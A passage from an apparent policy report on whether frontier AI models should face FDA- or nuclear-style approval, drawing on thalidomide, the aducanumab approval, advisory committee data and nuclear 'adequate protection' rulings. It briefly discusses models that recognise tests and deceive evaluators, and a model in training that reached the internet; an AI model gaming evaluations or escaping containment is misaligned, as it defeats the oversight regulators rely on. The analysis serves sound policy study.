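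Sexton admits that an FDA-like agency might take years to review a model that companies replace within months, and that a president could abuse the power to block releases. He therefore wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-limited, and reversible where possible, but he doesn't suggest how long they should last. If a ban expires after 90 days, the regulator has to justify renewing it, whereas if an approval expires, the developer has to show again that the model should be available. Sexton also wants oversight throughout development, but the only yes-or-no decision he proposes comes at release, so it wouldn't cover internal use.

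Either proposal would go further than the review the White House was considering in May, which might not have let anyone block a model. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight.

### What drug regulators have that AI regulators lack

Tests also improve when their results have consequences. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, and argue that each part strengthens the other. A drug company tests more thoroughly when it needs the results to win approval, especially if the regulator is harder to convince than its own managers. It also has a reason to be honest, because most of its future profits depend on drugs the regulator hasn't approved yet. This incentive should be at least as strong for AI developers, because their best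 models become outdated quickly.

The other conditions that help drug regulators are mostly weaker or missing for AI:

| Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy sells the same molecule that went through the trials | Developers and customers can retrain a model or give it new tools after approval |
| Doctors know most of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and how to measure them | Some of the worst harms have never happened |
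| Thousands of comparable patients provide the data | Models and their uses differ, so results are hard to combine |
| Hospitals, doctors and statisticians know that a trial is taking place | Companies do much of their testing in private and don't document all of it |
| Insurers and doctors make secret sales difficult | A company can use a model secretly without any customers |
| A failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf | Someone can steal or misuse an unreleased model |

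Carpenter and Ezell give most weight to two of these problems. Regulators may struggle to enforce limits on development and use, and AI testing lacks the large samples and well-defined risks that make drug trials informative. Enforcement is probably the more manageable problem for now, because few companies can afford a frontier training run and each run uses so much computing power that the suppliers should notice it. A regulator in one country would still have little control over developers who moved elsewhere.

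If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. This calculation assumes that later patients resemble those in the trial and that the drug behaves the same way outside the trial. The second assumption fails if a product can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen equipped 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road, and the company misled regulators until an employee told them the truth. Engineers designed that deception, but an AI model might learn to deceive its testers without anyone at its developer knowing.

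Drug regulators also rely on surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcomes patients care about. A trial may measure whether a tumour shrinks because waiting to see who survives would take years. Alignment tests are surrogates too, since they stand in for a model's conduct across all its later work. Researchers can eventually check whether shrinking a tumour helped patients live longer, but there is no large record of alignment failures to check test scores against.

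The drug record is discouraging for a policy of approving now and collecting better evidence later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, sponsors had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies, or 31%. An AI regulator could set stricter deadlines and withdraw approval from developers that missed them, but withdrawal would be difficult once millions of people depended on a model.

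Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude from this that approval can't work for AI. The 1906 law gave American drug regulators no veto over most new drugs, and they built the present system over decades as statistics and clinical trials improved. Lighter rules for AI, such as mandatory reporting, might similarly teach regulators what to test.

### Why a reviewer fears one mistake more than the other

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day review period. Doctors abroad then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but caused only 17 abnormal births in the United States, where companies had distributed it for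 trials. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for keeping it off the American market.

If thalidomide had been safe, hardly anyone would have noticed that Americans got a new sleeping pill a year late. A wrongful approval has identifiable victims, a known cause, and an official's signature on the decision. The victims of a wrongful delay die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. If the drug stays off the market, the evidence that it was safe may never appear. A reviewer who wants to avoid a scandal therefore has good reason to ask for another trial.

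People do sometimes blame the FDA for delay. In 1988 AIDS activists, many of them dying, protested outside its headquarters for faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created quicker routes to approval. Delay is also easier to see when other countries approve a product first. Sexton's example is a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia.

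A new AI agency wouldn't necessarily be as cautious as the FDA, because its officials could easily be blamed more for holding a model back than for approving a misaligned one. When Lutnick's order took Claude Fable 5 offline, its users and a powerful company knew whom to blame. If an approved model quietly made safety research worse, people might never trace the damage to the person who approved it. Officials who worry about losing a race with China may also fear delay more than misalignment.

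### How sure should a certifier be?

A simple calculation shows how much this blame can matter. Let H be the harm from a wrongful approval, B the benefit lost through a wrongful delay, and p the probability that the model is safe. Approval gains B with probability p and causes H with probability 1 − p. It is therefore worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means:

approve if p > H / (H + B)

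If a disaster would be 100 times as bad as losing the benefit, then H = 100 and B = 1, and the certifier should be about 99% (100/101) sure that the model is safe.

If the certifier feels only part of the harm, or feels it more than society does, we can multiply H by a number k, and the threshold becomes kH / (kH + B). A certifier who feels the whole harm (k = 1) still needs to be 99% sure, while one with k = 0.01 needs to be only 50% sure.

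A developer could have a k this low without being especially reckless. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they invested. If a company is worth $1 trillion and its model does $100 trillion of damage, the shareholders bear at most 1% of the harm. A regulator who fears a scandal might have a k of 10, and would need to be 99.9% sure (1,000/1,001).

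| Certifier | Required probability of safety | Model with a 95% chance of being safe | Model with a 99.5% chance of being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole (k = 1) | 99.0% | Refuse | Approve |
| Developer (k = 0.01) | 50.0% | Approve | Approve |
| Cautious regulator (k = 10) | 99.9% | Refuse | Refuse |

The developer is wrong about the first model, whose expected harm of 5 far exceeds its expected benefit of 0.95, and the regulator is wrong about the second, whose expected benefit of almost 1 exceeds its expected harm of 0.5. Both may have read the same safety case. Better tests would help the regulator judge p but would not change k.

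The developer also receives only part of the benefit, which its k leaves out. If it felt 1% of the harm and got 10% of the benefit, it would need to be about 91% sure, which is safer than 50% but still well below 99%. Some of its costs would lower that threshold. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel, so a long delay could leave it paying for computers it can't fully use.

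### Evidence on delay and deadlines

The economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 paper, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, gives the best-known estimate of what drug regulation costs. Peltzman found that the number of genuinely new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 afterwards, which his model of earlier trends did not predict. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

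Critics objected that Peltzman inferred the value of drugs largely from what people bought, although the law existed because patients and doctors often couldn't tell whether a drug worked. The decline in new drugs had also begun before 1962 and occurred in other countries too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States but only threefold in Britain, so American regulation might explain a roughly twofold fall. The delay therefore probably did harm, but less than Peltzman's before-and-after figures suggest.

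Drug trials conventionally allow an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what that chance should be for each disease by weighing the harm from bad approvals against the harm from missed treatments. The result was about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this calculation, the usual standard was much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

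A single standard for "adequately aligned" would probably have the same fault. A model that only answers students' questions can do far less damage than one that edits the training code for its successor, so a certifier should demand much stronger evidence about the second.

Deadlines are meant to make reviewers take delay seriously, but they can also make them careless. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a 2008 paper by Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that FDA approvals clustered in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's most serious warning. These estimates are very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the first ran from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA staff disputed the data. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review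 and be less safe regardless of the deadline. The result is still a warning for AI evaluators, who often get a few days for work that needs weeks.

In the formula, a deadline makes delay worse for the reviewer. Suppose the cautious regulator with k = 10 comes to treat a missed deadline as 20 times worse than the benefit society loses. Its threshold falls from 99.9% to about 98% (1,000/1,020), which is slightly too low. Congress could choose a milder penalty, but it would have to guess how cautious the regulator was to begin with.

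### When the harm may be irreversible

The formula treats approval as a single decision, but the FDA can withdraw a drug. Thalidomide did permanent damage to children, but withdrawing it prevented thousands more cases. H is therefore only the harm done before someone notices the problem and stops it. With AI, that may be nearly all the harm. A developer can't recall a stolen model, or easily undo a misaligned model's influence on its successors. Common Dreams adds that money can't compensate anyone for an existential catastrophe, so lawsuits and insurance can't replace control beforehand. Carpenter and Ezell see the same weakness in their own suggestion of learning from experience, because the first severe failure might be hard to escape.

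Irreversibility makes it more valuable to wait for information, even when a model already passes the threshold. Suppose again that the harm from an unsafe model (H) is 100 and the benefit from a safe one (B) is 1, and that a model has a 99.2% chance of being safe. Approving it now has an expected value of about 0.19 (0.992 minus 0.8). Suppose a six-month test would show for certain whether the model is safe, but the delay would lose a tenth of the benefit. Waiting is then worth about 0.89, because the developer would release the model only if it was safe. But if someone could recall a bad model after 1% of the damage, approving it now would be worth about 0.98, which is more than waiting.

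The case for waiting depends on learning something from it. If the model recognises the six-month test and the certifier learns nothing from the result, waiting is worth only about 0.09, half as much as approving immediately. A certifier that delays a model should therefore be able to say what evidence it expects and how that evidence could change the decision. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against choosing the strictest rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. Delay can do irreversible harm too, for instance if patients die before a model helps to find a treatment.

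Drug regulators limit irreversible harm by having a drug tested on a few people first, so a dangerous drug in a trial of 50 volunteers harms at most those 50. Sexton's plan to give trusted users early access applies the same idea to AI, and it should work reasonably well against misuse. It works less well against misalignment, because the first users of a new model are usually the developer's own researchers, who may already be using it to build the next model.

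## The approval of aducanumab against expert advice

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Seven months earlier the agency had consulted 11 outside experts, and none of them would accept the company's main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA was allowed to approve it anyway because its advisory committees only advise. Several proposals for AI would also have expert panels help judge models. A panel controls very little if someone else writes its questions and can approve on grounds the panel never discussed.

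### Two identical trials with different results

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. In 2015 its maker, Biogen, began two large trials of the same design, Study 301 and Study 302, to test whether the drug slowed patients' mental decline. Biogen stopped both in March 2019 after an independent committee judged from interim data that they were unlikely to succeed. When later data were added, Study 302 showed a benefit but Study 301 did not.

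If a drug does nothing and each of two trials has the conventional 2.5% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% (1 minus 0.975 squared), and the chance that both do is about 0.06%. A success in one trial therefore means much less when an identical trial has failed. Likewise, a pass on a sabotage test would mean much less if the developer had run the test twice on the same model and relied on the better result.

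Biogen and the FDA spent the next year trying to explain the difference. People who choose their analyses after seeing the results can find real causes, but they can also mistake chance for a pattern.

### The four votes of November 2020

The committee met on 6 November 2020. FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) gives the wording of the questions, and *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives the votes.

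| What the FDA asked | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, "viewed independently and without regard for Study 301", provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a smaller and earlier trial, provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen presented strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| In light of all the analyses, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

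In its first question, the FDA told panel members to set aside the most important evidence against the drug, and most of them still answered no. They also accused the agency of bias in presenting the analyses, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate* (2020).

The third question, which turned out to matter most, was whether the drug affected the disease's biology. It did not cover whether that effect would help patients. Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, told the meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", so members had little reason to discuss whether the effect would help.

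### Approval on a different ground

The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug's improvement of a surrogate endpoint is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

In April 2021 an internal FDA council responded unfavourably to the case for ordinary approval. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it was considering the accelerated route, and it approved the drug on 7 June. It never asked the outside committee or the internal council about that route, according to House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). (Aduhelm was the drug's brand name.)

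The FDA had substantial reasons for the approval, which Dunn (2021) explained to the committee's chair that day in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*. He accepted that the conflicting trials left the benefit uncertain, but argued that accelerated approval exists for drugs with this kind of uncertainty. The evidence that aducanumab reduced plaque was strong. In one of the two large trials, reduced plaque was also associated with better outcomes for patients, and early results for two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, suggested the same relationship. Some of those early results had appeared only after the committee met.

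The need was also great. More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's, and the FDA had approved no new treatment since 2003. Patients who waited years for another trial would lose abilities that a later approval could not restore. A British charity quoted by the Science Media Centre said that people with the disease had spoken "powerfully and movingly" to the committee. Approval would let patients and their doctors weigh the risk while the confirmatory trial went ahead.

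Later evidence partly supports the FDA's view of amyloid. A large trial showed in 2022 that lecanemab slows patients' decline, and the FDA gave traditional approval to lecanemab in 2023 and to donanemab in 2024. But gantenerumab, another anti-amyloid antibody, failed two trials in 2022, so reducing plaque doesn't guarantee a benefit to patients.

The FDA had a weaker case for departing from its own past position. Its 2018 guidance, still in force, said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that such effects on amyloid would predict a benefit, and Dunn doesn't explain the change in his memo. His colleagues also disagreed with one another. The statistics office opposed any approval, the lead clinical reviewer wanted ordinary approval, and the senior directors chose the accelerated route.

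Three committee members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

After the approval, several large hospitals and insurers refused to provide or cover the drug, which Biogen had priced at $56,000 a year, and in 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen stopped selling aducanumab in 2024. It also ended the confirmatory trial, which the FDA had given it until 2029 to complete, so nobody may ever learn whether the drug worked. Hospitals and insurers in effect acted as a second check after approval. A frontier model that its developer uses only internally has no such check, because nobody outside has to buy it.

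The FDA's appeal to patient choice also applies poorly to frontier AI, because a misaligned model could harm people who never agreed to its use, whereas the risks of an unproven drug fall mostly on the patient who chooses to take it.

### Contacts between the agency and the company

The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year starting in July 2019. The agency had no official record of at least 66 of them. FDA statisticians joined the working group at first, but their colleagues stopped inviting them after they raised concerns about the analyses.

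The FDA and Biogen also wrote the advisory committee's briefing document together. FDA staff once asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had drafted and move it into the company's own section. The statisticians got a draft two or three days before their comments were due.

The FDA's internal review, finished eight days before the approval, found the early contacts appropriate given the need for a treatment. It also found that the agency should not have used a joint document when its offices disagreed so strongly. Both conclusions are reasonable. A regulator has to talk to companies to understand difficult data, but officials who spend a year trying to make sense of a failed programme may come to want it to succeed. Evaluators who work inside an AI developer for months run the same risk. Two precautions are to keep anyone who helped build a safety case from judging it and to give dissenting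 staff their own section in whatever the panel reads.

The HHS inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and found three of them troubling, including aducanumab's. The sample included ten drugs that people had already flagged, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how common the problem is. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) notes that the inspector general found no malfeasance or systemic problems.

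Another of the three, eteplirsen, treats a fatal muscle disease. The director of the FDA's drug centre approved it in 2016 over the objections of her own review team and an 8–6 committee vote that the evidence was insufficient. The agency later approved three similar drugs on similar evidence. A reviewer of one of them doubted that it met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. Neither the law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely" precisely, so each exception can lower the standard for the next applicant. A standard of "adequately aligned" for AI would be at least as easy to loosen in this way.

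### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against its advisers 22% of the time. When they disagreed, the FDA was usually more cautious than its advisers about approvals but less cautious about products already on sale. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA departed from the committee's advice after 13 of 27 meetings on safety measures, and did less than the committee wanted in 12 of those cases.

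Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, covered 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. Kesselheim was one of the authors. Of the 298 votes they could compare with a decision, the FDA followed 88%, but when it disagreed about new drugs it was usually more willing to approve than its advisers. The two studies seem to conflict mainly because they waited for different lengths of time. Zhang and her co-authors counted only what the FDA did within a year, while Daval and colleagues also followed decisions to November 2022:

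| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee voted yes, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee voted no, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

The median time from a negative vote to an approval was 700 days, so many of the later approvals probably relied on new evidence. Aducanumab was approved after 213 days, which makes it one of the few quick reversals.

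Frequent agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees doesn't prove that the committees have much influence. The agency may find their advice persuasive, but committee members may also anticipate its decision, or it may arrange meetings to favour the answer it wants. It also chooses which drugs the committees review. Daval and colleagues cite research showing that the share of new drugs reviewed by a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

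### Committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA then nearly stopped using advisory committees. Under Marty Makary, who became commissioner in spring 2025, the number of meetings fell by 65% from 2024 to 2025, and the agency held none on drugs for nine months. A senior official quoted in Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review* called the committees slow and costly. He complained that companies groom the public speakers, and that some panellists have financial conflicts or don't read the papers. These are fair worries, though Zhang and colleagues found no link between public speakers or conflicts of interest and disagreement between the committees and the agency.

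FDA advisory meetings resumed on 30 April 2026, when a panel voted 6–3 against a breast cancer drug. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, told McKenzie in *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* that members had fixated on whether patients lived longer. The trial wasn't designed to settle that, and the FDA had asked the panel a different question.

Makary left soon afterwards, and his successors scheduled more meetings, two of them on treatments the FDA had already rejected. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* reports that the committee for both had only four standing members, and that the agency could name the panel as late as two days before a meeting. In September, FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new members.

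In July a different panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids). Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, describes the vote as a victory for Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., despite a lack of substantive evidence that the peptides were safe or useful. The week before, FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

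### Should a panel's vote bind?

The argument for making an expert panel's decisions binding is that its members have less to lose by saying no than agency officials do. Officials have to deal with the company again, answer to politicians and face the people who want the product. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, overruled its own reactor committee in 1956. Officials at an AI agency would face similar pressure whenever they feared losing a race with China.

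The peptide vote is a good argument against making committee votes binding. If it had been binding, the FDA would have had to accept a recommendation that its own staff had reason to distrust. Governments would also try harder to pack a panel they couldn't overrule. Voters can punish a president for a bad commissioner, but hardly anyone knows who sits on a committee. Part-time experts may understand a model less well than agency staff who have tested it for months.

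According to figures from Daval and colleagues, requiring the FDA to follow both "yes" and "no" votes from its expert panels would have blocked 8 approvals during the first year and forced 22 that the agency was holding back. A better rule for AI would make only a "no" binding, until the panel votes again, and leave the agency free to refuse after a "yes".

Requiring the panel's approval as well as the agency's would reduce wrongful approvals but increase wrongful delays. Suppose each passes 10% of unsafe models and rejects 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve cuts wrongful approvals to 1% of unsafe models but raises wrongful rejections to 19% of safe ones. As with back-checking, a second judge adds little protection if both rely on a test that the model recognises. The panel's veto is therefore most useful where the harm would be hard to reverse,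 as when a model helps to build its successor, and where the panel can obtain its own evidence.

Even a binding vote might not have stopped aducanumab, because the committee never voted on the ground the FDA used to approve it. Similarly, if a panel found the evidence of model A's alignment inadequate, an AI agency might approve A anyway because its monitoring had improved. That could be a good reason, but the panel should have to vote on it first. The FDA had seven months to call the committee back. A second vote can change the result. In the study by Daval and colleagues, eight drugs went back to a committee, and six of them went from a "no" to a "yes".

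The panel should also be able to rewrite its questions so that they cover all the evidence together. Asking the panel to judge A's test results "without regard for" incidents during internal use would repeat the FDA's mistake.

Where a panel remains advisory, an agency that overrules it should have to publish its reasons before the decision takes effect and answer each main objection. Dunn's memo, which went out on the day of approval, said the FDA had considered "a wide range of views" but didn't set out the statisticians' case. A duty to explain won't stop a determined official, but it gives courts, legislators and customers something specific to challenge.

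Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, and it has an internal council to keep accelerated approvals consistent. The HHS inspector general recommended that the agency define which applications must go to that council. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026, so the agency still decides when to consult the council.

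## Nuclear licensing and the meaning of "adequate protection"

American nuclear regulators have spent decades interpreting a phrase at least as vague as the FDA's "reasonably likely". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows a reactor to operate only if it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act doesn't define "adequate", so the regulator decides how much protection is enough. The regulator's methods, deadlines and aims have changed a great deal since 1954 under the same wording.

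### A permit to build near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a reactor, later known as Fermi 1, on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a fairly new type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The Atomic Energy Commission's committee of expert advisers on reactor safety wrote a report that was "at best noncommittal" about whether Fermi 1 would be safe to run, according to the Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The Commission issued a construction permit in August anyway, without a public hearing.

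Three labor unions challenged the permit. After long hearings, the Commission confirmed it in 1959, finding "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could operate at the site without undue risk. It also admitted that nobody had established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material. It expected further research to answer that question before the company asked for permission to operate.

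An appeals court ruled for the unions in 1960, holding that the Commission had to reach a definite conclusion about safety before construction. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 1961.

### Why the Court let the judgement wait

Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had planned for licensing in steps. A company gets a construction permit, builds the reactor and then applies for an operating licence. The Act clearly requires a finding of adequate protection at the last step but doesn't specify what the Commission must find at the first. The Commission had filled this gap with a regulation that allowed a provisional permit based on incomplete information.

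Brennan thought this sensible because reactor technology was changing quickly, and engineers might solve a problem during construction that had seemed unsolvable beforehand. He also gave weight to the Commission's reading of its own regulation and of the Act, especially because a congressional committee had heard about the practice many times without objecting.

The ruling gave the Commission wide discretion to decide how much confidence "reasonable assurance" required. The Commission used the phrase at both steps, but said openly that it would demand a higher degree of assurance before operation.

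The unions also argued that the Commission would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent heavily on the reactor. Brennan replied that the law barred the Commission from considering that money, and that the company was building at its own risk. Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented with Justice Hugo Black, wrote that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant.

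Money already spent can change the decision even if the regulator is rational. Suppose a reactor costs $100 million to build, will produce electricity worth $120 million, and has expected accident costs of $50 million. Before construction, the project would lose $30 million (120 − 100 − 50), so a regulator weighing costs and benefits should refuse it. After construction, the $100 million is gone either way and running the reactor gains $70 million (120 − 50), so the same regulator should approve it, even though the reactor is no safer than before. A regulator who asks only whether the reactor is safe enough avoids this problem, which is a good reason for the rule Brennan relied on.

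The Commission later allowed Fermi 1 to operate, and part of its fuel melted on 5 October 1966. Nobody was injured. In a dissent from the Supreme Court's *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), Douglas noted that the reactor had never returned to regular operation.

The accident doesn't prove that Douglas was right about momentum, since the Commission might have licensed the same reactor even if no money had been spent on it. A 1971 article is somewhat better evidence for his view. It found that the Commission had automatically turned construction permits for power plants into operating licences. The Commission's reviews may still have been sound, since it could make companies fix their reactors until they passed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a review works if nobody ever fails it.

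The Court's reasoning fits AI training only partly. Building a reactor releases no radiation, so postponing the judgement until Fermi 1 was finished put nobody in danger. Training can itself do harm, as OpenAI found in September 2026 when a model in training got onto the internet. A certifier should therefore want more assurance before model B is trained than the Commission wanted before construction. But the money already spent may create less pressure to approve B. A reactor that can't run is close to worthless, while a developer can retrain a bad model or reuse its base, as OpenAI hoped to do after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A certifier could also reduce this pressure by setting the conditions for using B before the developer has paid to train it.

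### What the courts have said about "adequate"

"Adequate protection" describes how safe a reactor must be, and "reasonable assurance" describes how sure the regulator must be that the reactor meets that standard. Neither phrase comes with a number, so someone has to supply one, at least implicitly.

In the early 1970s a Commission licensing board declined to do so. Columbia University wanted to run a research reactor on its Manhattan campus, and the Commission had no general accident standards for that type of reactor. The board refused to say whether an accident would endanger the public, because it would have had to rely on "its own personal views" about how much protection people deserved. An appeal board overruled it and granted the licence, relying partly on tests by the reactor's manufacturer. A federal appeals court upheld the licence, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case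 over Douglas's dissent.

Judges have been less willing to defer to the regulator on whether it may weigh safety against cost. By the 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the old Commission's regulatory work. In 1985 it adopted a rule on "backfits", which are changes it orders to plants it has already licensed. The rule generally allowed a backfit only if it would make a plant substantially safer and was worth the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued.

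The D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) found two tiers of protection in the Act. Suppose the NRC thinks a plant should have a $50 million backup pump. If the plant needs the pump for adequate protection, the NRC must order it, even if the owner says it can't afford it. If the plant is already adequate without the pump, the NRC may still order it but can first consider whether it is worth $50 million. The NRC can't consider cost when it decides what is adequate or when it applies that standard to a plant. The court cited a 1973 decision in which the old Commission had explained that a plant is "no safer because it is needed". Adequate protection doesn't have to mean zero risk, however.

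The 1985 rule exempted backfits needed for adequate protection from the cost test. But the NRC told the court that it would weigh costs if it tightened the meaning of adequate protection. The court struck down the whole rule as "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and suspected that the NRC had made it vague on purpose. The NRC wrote a clearer version in 1988, which the same court upheld in 1989, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

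The 1987 decision is hard to enforce because the NRC itself decides whether adequate protection requires the pump. If the commissioners privately think the pump is too expensive, they can say that the plant is adequate without it and then reject it on cost. A court would struggle to catch them unless they gave the real reason.

Vague standards also gave power to junior officials. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that before 1985 NRC staff disagreed about what counted as a backfit. Utilities believed that to get permission to operate, they had to make the changes individual reviewers wanted, although the NRC had not analysed whether those changes were worthwhile. The NRC itself found that some of them had not made plants safer.

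### Attempts to give the standard numbers

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that compare nuclear risk with the other risks people face. For people living near a plant, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of sudden accidental death, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance each year of dying in an accident, so the first goal allowed an added risk of about 5 in 10 million a year. The NRC treated these figures as aims, not legal requirements, so they did not define adequate protection.

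Nobody can check such a goal by counting deaths. If 10,000 people live near a plant that exactly meets the first goal, one of them would die in a reactor accident about every 200 years. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each part fails and combines the estimates. If a main pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails 1% of the time, the plant loses both about once in 10,000 years. But if a flood also disables both pumps once in 1,000 years, the true rate is 11 times as high. The Union of Concerned Scientists had also objected that the 1985 rule encouraged too much reliance on this method.

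The NRC now relies more on probabilistic risk assessment, which is central to Part 53, a new voluntary licensing route it approved in March 2026. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, whereas the older rules prescribed more of the requirements. This suits unusual designs, but it also gives applicants a part in setting the standard.

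A numerical goal for alignment would have a weaker basis than one for reactor safety. Engineers can estimate reactor risk partly from the failure records of components such as pumps. Alignment lacks comparable records, and a model might behave better when it is being tested.

### New aims under the same words

The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 May, requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The new rules must give the agency at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep operating. Caps on the NRC's hourly fees enforce these deadlines, so the agency loses income if a review runs too long. The order also requires the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security, in addition to safety,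 in licensing decisions.

Trump's complaint that regulation has held back nuclear power is a serious one. According to the order, companies completed 133 reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. A regulator that looks only at radiation will also miss the air pollution and other harms caused by alternative ways of producing electricity. But regulation doesn't explain the whole decline, since nuclear plants are expensive to build and have had to compete with cheap natural gas.

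A president can't repeal the Atomic Energy Act, and the order requires the NRC to follow existing law. The 1987 decision should therefore still stop the NRC from using the country's need for electricity as a reason to call a plant's protection adequate. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency simply because a law is ambiguous. But it accepted that Congress can leave some decisions to an agency by using words like "reasonable", and "adequate" is probably another such word. Commissioners who want to approve more reactors therefore have considerable discretion to do so.

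Other parts of the order affect the NRC's independence and expertise. The agency had to write the new rules with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting body. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reports that a White House official said the orders signed that day would not remove any commissioners, but Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, the following month. Another order created a way for the Energy and Defense departments to authorise some reactors on federal land without a direct role for the NRC.

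The agency has also lost experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that "interns and fellows" would replace its most senior people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The proposed 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs.

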